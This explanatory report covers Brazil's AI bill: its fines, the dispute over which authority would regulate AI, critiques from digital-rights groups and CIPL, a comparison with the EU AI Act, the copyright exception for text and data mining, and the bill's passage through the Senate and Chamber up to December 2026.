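### Fines and other penalties

Suppose the authority finds that the bank never tested its program as Article 20 requires. Under Article 36 it could warn the bank, publicise the infraction, bar the bank from sandboxes for up to five years, forbid it to process certain databases, or suspend the program, even permanently. It could also fine the bank up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes, capped at R$50 million per infraction.

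The ceiling takes effect once revenue passes R$2.5 billion, because 2% of R$2.5 billion is R$50 million.

| Group's revenue in Brazil | 2% of revenue | Maximum fine per infraction |
|---|---|---|
| R$500 million | R$10 million | R$10 million |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million |
| R$40 billion | R$800 million | R$50 million |

For the largest group in the table, the maximum fine is 0.125% of revenue, a smaller share than a medium-sized company could have to pay. The words "per infraction" could have changed this. If a faulty program wrongly refused 4,000 people, the authority might have counted one infraction or 4,000, because the bill left the method of calculation to later rules. For a large bank, losing the use of its scoring program could easily cost more than a single fine.

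The authority would have to weigh twelve factors, including how serious the violation was, whether the company acted in good faith, what it gained and whether it had offended before. Joining a voluntary code of good practice could count as a sign of good faith. For excessive-risk systems, a company would face a partial or total suspension of its activities as well as a fine. Fines would not go to Lúcia, whose claim for compensation is separate.

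The LGPD has the same 2% limit and R$50 million ceiling. If the bank's mistake also broke data protection law, two authorities could each have fined it. Machado and colleagues warned that such double punishment would end up in court. Article 36 requires the AI authority to take into account any final administrative penalty for the same act, but it does not forbid a second fine.

### Why the bill named no authority

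Article 32 requires only that the Executive designate the competent authority. Pacheco repeats this in his justification without giving a reason. The most likely explanation is Article 61 of the Constitution, under which only the president can propose laws that create ministries and other federal bodies. If a senator's bill creates one, the courts can strike that part down because the wrong branch of government proposed it (*vício de iniciativa*).

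In 2018 President Michel Temer cited this rule when he vetoed the LGPD articles creating the ANPD. He then created the authority himself through a provisional measure.

The rule explains why Pacheco could not create a regulator, but not as clearly why he did not choose the ANPD, which already existed by 2023. Giving an existing federal body new powers is constitutionally uncertain, however, and leaving the choice to the Executive avoided that risk. Leaving the choice open also meant nobody could judge whether the future regulator would have the staff, expertise or independence for the job.

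### The ANPD's claim

The ANPD wanted the role. It published two analyses of the bill, dated 6 July and 17 October 2023 (ANPD, 2024). In the first, Machado and colleagues argued that a separate AI regulator would duplicate the ANPD's work. The two bodies might write different rules on the same right to an explanation, and companies would have to satisfy both. They argued that a single authority would interpret the AI and data protection laws consistently and make compliance cheaper.

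The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, was arguing for its own expansion. Its argument is strong for credit, recruitment and health, where AI systems rely on personal data. It is weaker for a safety device in a water network, which is on the same high-risk list but may use no personal data. The joint opinion the ANPD cited in support also came from two European data protection bodies.

The second analysis gave other bodies a larger role. According to Allevato (2024), in *ANPD's Compiled Technical Notes In 2023*, the ANPD proposed a model in which it would be the central regulator, the Executive would make policy, sector regulators would coordinate with the ANPD, and an advisory council would involve the public.

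The Senate moved towards this model slowly. Its April 2024 draft still let the Executive choose the authority. The text it approved in December 2024 set up a national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA) under the ANPD's supervision, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Data Privacy Brasil's *Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) explains that the ANPD would coordinate the system, issue general rules and regulate any activity that had no regulator of its own. A Senado Federal report records earlier amendments against that last power.

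After the vote, speakers at Chamber hearings in 2025 still disagreed over whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and Anatel, the telecommunications agency, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

### The Executive's bill of December 2025

On 8 December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill, PL 6237/2025, to organise the SIA. According to CGI.br (2026), the government wanted to avoid a *vício de iniciativa*, a constitutional defect in who introduces a bill. The Senate had named the ANPD in a bill that began with a senator, and a bill from the president would give the arrangement a sounder constitutional basis.

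The government also changed the arrangement by putting a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the system. The heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD would sit on the council. It would approve strategic guidelines for regulation, and the ANPD and the sector regulators would carry them out. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the government's text in full.

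The ANPD would write binding general rules, such as those on impact assessments and incident reports, and would have full powers where no sector regulator exists. Sector regulators would supervise and punish in their own sectors. The bill leaves the choice of sector authorities to a later act, but if the government included the Central Bank, a bank would probably answer to it.

The government's bill settles more of the division of labour than Pacheco's text did, but it gives ministers more influence over the regulator. The ANPD had meanwhile become a full regulatory agency, with new duties such as enforcing a law on children's safety online, as ANPD's *Nota Técnica 20* (2026) describes. Under the government's bill, the ANPD would have one seat on a council where ministers could outvote it on the guidelines it had to follow. In late May 2026 the Chamber had not yet voted on either bill, according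 to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

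## How was the bill received, and what became of it?

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, published a letter supporting the bill on 14 June 2023, six weeks after Pacheco filed it. In August it published a technical note in which Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), of the research group LAPIN, reviewed the bill article by article and proposed new wording.

They supported the bill in large part because it would replace PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had passed under an urgent procedure without wide public participation. PL 21/2020 required no impact assessment, and victims had to prove that a company was at fault for the behaviour of a system its own developers might not understand. Azevedo and colleagues praised Pacheco's bill for combining rights that people could use with duties that increased with risk.

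### What the coalition wanted changed

They proposed a definition of an affected person, which the bill lacked, and made it cover groups, on the model of the Consumer Defence Code, which can treat a whole community as a consumer. They also proposed replacing the supplier and the operator with a developer, a supplier and an *aplicador*, meaning whoever puts a system into use. A city health department that built its own program to process data on dengue patients would be both developer and *aplicador*.

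They also rewrote Article 7 so that people would receive information whenever they interacted with an AI system or it processed their personal data. This would clearly cover loan applicants and passers-by whose faces a street camera scans. They wanted Article 32 to give the authority its own budget and the freedom to make its own decisions, whichever body the Executive chose for the role.

Azevedo and colleagues had a larger complaint about auditing. Article 3 names auditability as a principle, but they said the bill then does little with it. They wanted the supervisory authority and accredited outside researchers to be able to inspect systems regardless of trade secrets. Their best example was COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica, not the vendor or a regulator, reported that it discriminated against Black defendants.

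The bill allowed for more outside review than its critics suggested, because the authority could require outsiders to carry out or audit an impact assessment. But that power covered only high-risk systems, and outside audits would have been one of the few ways to catch a private company that had wrongly rated its product as harmless.

The bill would have let Brazilian authorities use a program like COMPAS, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, because it allowed such estimates as a high-risk use. Azevedo and colleagues wrote that the subjects most in need of further debate were public security, facial recognition, excessive risk and the choice of supervisory authority.

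Their evidence on facial recognition included a 2018 experiment by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ did worst on darker-skinned women. Such errors would affect a majority in Brazil, where 56% of people describe themselves as mixed-race or Black. But the experiment tested how well the programs guessed a person's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a list of suspects. They also cited reports of wrongful arrests in Brazil, which are more relevant.

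They proposed deleting the paragraph of Article 7 that requires a notice where emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use, and addressed the subject under the risk categories instead. This was probably because requiring a notice implies that the practice is acceptable.

### What business objected to

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the American law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, sent detailed comments in January 2024. The firm and more than 85 member companies fund CIPL, which says that its comments do not represent any one member. CIPL welcomed the grading of duties by risk, the voluntary codes of practice, the regulatory sandbox, and the rule that an impact assessment must record benefits as well as risks.

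Its main objection to the risk lists was that they were rigid. It wanted a "rebuttable presumption", under which a listed use would count as high or excessive risk unless the company showed that the danger was lower in its particular setting. This is a good argument for the high-risk list, since an impact assessment of a program that books medical appointments would bring little benefit. The argument is much weaker for the bans, because a company could then deploy a manipulative product and argue about the risk afterwards.

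CIPL also thought the definition of an AI system was so broad that it might cover virtually any software, even "a sophisticated excel sheet", because its list of methods included logic and knowledge representation. The logician Carnielli had thought the same list too narrow. CIPL overstated the case, since Article 4 requires a system to infer how to reach its objectives and an ordinary spreadsheet only carries out a formula. The definition would have covered programs that reason from hand-written rules, and perhaps it should have, since wrongly refusing someone a benefit does the same harm when a person wrote the rule.

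To fix the bill's definition of an AI system, CIPL proposed adopting the OECD's. The version it quoted lists predictions, recommendations and decisions but omits "content", which the OECD had added in November 2023. With that wording, the bill's definition would still have omitted generated text and images.

CIPL asked that each company's liability depend on its share in causing the harm and its ability to prevent it. Article 27 already met the first half of that request by limiting strict liability to each company's participation in the damage. CIPL and the jurists disagreed about the second half. CIPL thought that making the developer pay for an error nobody could have foreseen might discourage investment, and the jurists answered that the victim would otherwise bear the loss.

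Cueva told Congress that the Chamber's fault-based rules broke with Brazilian tradition, and he had a point. The Civil Code already imposes strict liability on activities that by their nature create risks for others, and the Consumer Defence Code does so for defective products. A bank can spread the cost of rare errors over all its customers. CIPL had a stronger case about open-source developers, because a supplier under Article 4 includes someone who gives a system away, and a volunteer has no customers to share that cost.

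Many of these comments concerned compliance costs. The drafters had sought to limit those costs by applying the expensive duties only to high-risk systems and letting the authority lighten them for small companies. But every system would still have had to be classified under Article 13, and explanations would have been required on request under Article 8, even for harmless products.

CIPL worried that the public database of high-risk systems could help fraudsters by describing how banks detect fraud. An exception for security, alongside the one for trade secrets, would have met this objection.

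### Did the bill copy Europe?

It did in part. The relevant comparison is with the AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, since that was the version available for most of the time the jurists were working.

| Matter | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Original text, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities | The same three, worded differently |
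| Live biometric identification by police | Banned, with exceptions for finding victims, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes | Unlawful until a federal law allowed it, and then only in three cases |
| High-risk uses | Eight areas, plus safety parts of products that EU law already regulated | Fourteen uses |
| Rights for individuals | No chapter | Articles 5 to 12 |
| Compensation for harm | No rules | Articles 27 to 29 |
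| Highest fine | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infraction |

Twelve of the fourteen high-risk uses have a counterpart in the European Commission's list, and some of the police entries closely follow its wording. The two exceptions are autonomous vehicles and health, which the EU handled mainly through its product safety laws. The duties on high-risk systems in Article 20 are also close to the European ones, and include the same warning that human supervisors tend to trust a machine too readily.

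The bill's definition of an AI system draws on more varied sources. The European Commission's definition included "content" among a system's outputs. The Brazilian one ends with predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence "the virtual or real environment", which is nearly the wording the OECD adopted in 2019, before generative AI was a public concern. That is probably why the bill doesn't mention generated content. Brazil would have done better to follow the European text more closely on this point.

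The chapter on rights is the strongest evidence against the charge that the bill copied the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed a product-safety law for companies and inspectors, and left individuals' rights to the EU's data protection regulation. The European Parliament voted to add a right to an explanation in June 2023, six months after Brazil's jurists had included one in their draft.

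The bill's liability rules are less original than a comparison with the 2021 proposal suggests. In October 2020 the European Parliament had asked the Commission for strict liability for high-risk AI and a presumption of fault for other AI, the same division as in Article 27. The Commission instead proposed a milder, separate directive in September 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, then abandoned it in 2025. Whether or not the jurists drew on the Parliament's resolution, Brazil would have enacted a rule that the EU had considered but not adopted.

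CIPL, by contrast, objected that the bill's list of AI actors differed from those in other jurisdictions, and it proposed adding international compatibility to the foundations in Article 2. A closer match to EU law would have lowered costs for a company selling the same product in Brazil and the EU.

### Article 42 and copyright

Brazil's copyright law dates from 1998 and has no exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections in search of patterns. Article 42 would have created one. It allowed research organisations, journalists, museums, archives and libraries to extract, reproduce, store and transform protected works for mining in AI systems, on four conditions:

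- the aim is not simply to reproduce, display or spread the original work;
- the use goes no further than its purpose requires;
- it does not unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests;
- it does not compete with the normal exploitation of the works.

Whoever made the copies had to store them securely and only for as long as necessary. A second paragraph extended the exception to "other analytical activities" in AI systems, which anyone could carry out if they had lawful access to the works and did not communicate them to the public.

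That second paragraph posed the greatest threat to rights holders. Article 4 defines mining as a way of producing information for the "development or use" of AI systems, which easily covers training a commercial model. Suppose a company lawfully obtains a million recordings and trains a program that composes sambas. The company could argue that its training copies don't compete with anything because nobody hears them, while the record labels could argue that the sambas compete with their own. Both are reasonable readings of the fourth condition, and the bill's text does not make clear which is correct.

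The music industry had particular reason to want a clearer answer, because a program trained on recordings can produce cheaper ones that shops and advertisers may choose for background music. Article 42 gave musicians no payment and no right to refuse the use of their work, whereas the EU's 2019 copyright directive at least lets owners opt out of commercial mining. Article 42 also did not require companies to disclose which works they had used, so a composer might have lacked the evidence to sue.

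There was also a case for the exception. Pacheco wanted data to circulate as a common good, and a small Brazilian laboratory could hardly negotiate with every author whose text it needed. Azevedo and colleagues worried that AI systems would erase traditional knowledge because their training data comes mostly from dominant cultures. Making Brazilian works harder to use could worsen this, although requiring payment need not do so if licences are simple and cheap.

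### The CTIA and the Senate-approved text

The Senate appointed the 13 full members of its temporary committee on AI (CTIA) on 15 August 2023. Two days later they elected Senator Carlos Viana as chair, and he made Eduardo Gomes rapporteur, according to a Senado Federal record. Gomes had suggested creating the Commission of Jurists the year before. Styvenson Valentim and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, who had each written one of the older AI bills, were also members.

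The committee's work took much longer than the jurists' had. Gomes presented a first replacement text in April 2024, and senators responded with amendments. After mid-June, he submitted a report to the committee that dealt with 148 of them. He accepted 26 in full and 23 in part, according to another Senado Federal document. He produced another version in late November. By then the industry confederation CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill, Brasil de Fato reported. They were objecting to Gomes's text, so their resistance is weak evidence of what they had thought of Pacheco's.

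The Senate passed the replacement on 10 December 2024. The official log of Pacheco's bill records four senators against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

| Matter | Original text | Senate-approved text |
|---|---|---|
| What AI produces | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content, with rules for generative and general-purpose systems |
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for every system | Optional, except for generative and general-purpose systems |
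| Explanation and review | Explanation for any system; review where the effects are significant | Both only for high-risk systems |
| Bans | Three | Adds predicting crime from personal traits or past behaviour, autonomous weapons, and systems for making child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk list | Includes credit scoring and all health applications | Drops credit scoring; covers health only where there is a relevant risk |
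| Liability | Strict for high risk, presumed fault for the rest | Leaves the matter to the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code |
| Copyright | Exception for mining, with no payment | Disclosure, a right to refuse and payment for training |

Companies gained the most from the changes to daily obligations. The special liability rules disappeared, and shoppers could no longer demand to know why a website had recommended a product. Rejected loan applicants lost more. Credit scoring was no longer on the high-risk list, so the bill's own rights to an explanation and a review didn't apply to them. They would still have the LGPD's right of review.

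Digital-rights groups won the ban on crime prediction and a division of roles much like the one Azevedo and colleagues had proposed. Their success on facial recognition is less clear. The Senate-approved text bans live identification in public places, but with exceptions such as recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants. It also drops the requirement in Article 15 of the original bill that police wait for a further federal law. The new ban could therefore permit more scanning than the original moratorium.

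The bill's approach to copyright changed fundamentally. Companies that used creators' works for training would have to tell the creators and pay them, Vilela reported. Research bodies, journalism, museums, archives, libraries and schools could still use works for free, as long as they had no commercial purpose.

### In the Chamber

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) names Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Canziani had been rapporteur of PL 21/2020, the bill the Senate had just shelved. Data Privacy Brasil counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, after which Ribeiro was to write his report.

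Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, had hoped for a committee vote by 9 June 2026 and a vote of the full house by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he postponed the vote because the text was still unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The Senate has the last word on the Chamber's amendments, so it could have rejected any that senators disliked.

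By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. In the meantime, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), companies had no general AI law to follow but had to obey strict rules from the electoral court. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached to it for joint consideration, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there on 5 November, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) described the bill's rule on paying rights holders.

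On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December. The 2027 budget was among the main priorities, and the Chamber fast-tracked sixteen bills the same day, including one on taxing data-centre services (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). The newly elected deputies take their seats on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, many unfinished bills are archived at that point, but those from the Senate are not. The special committee would still cease to exist, and the new Chamber would have to decide who takes over Ribeiro's work.
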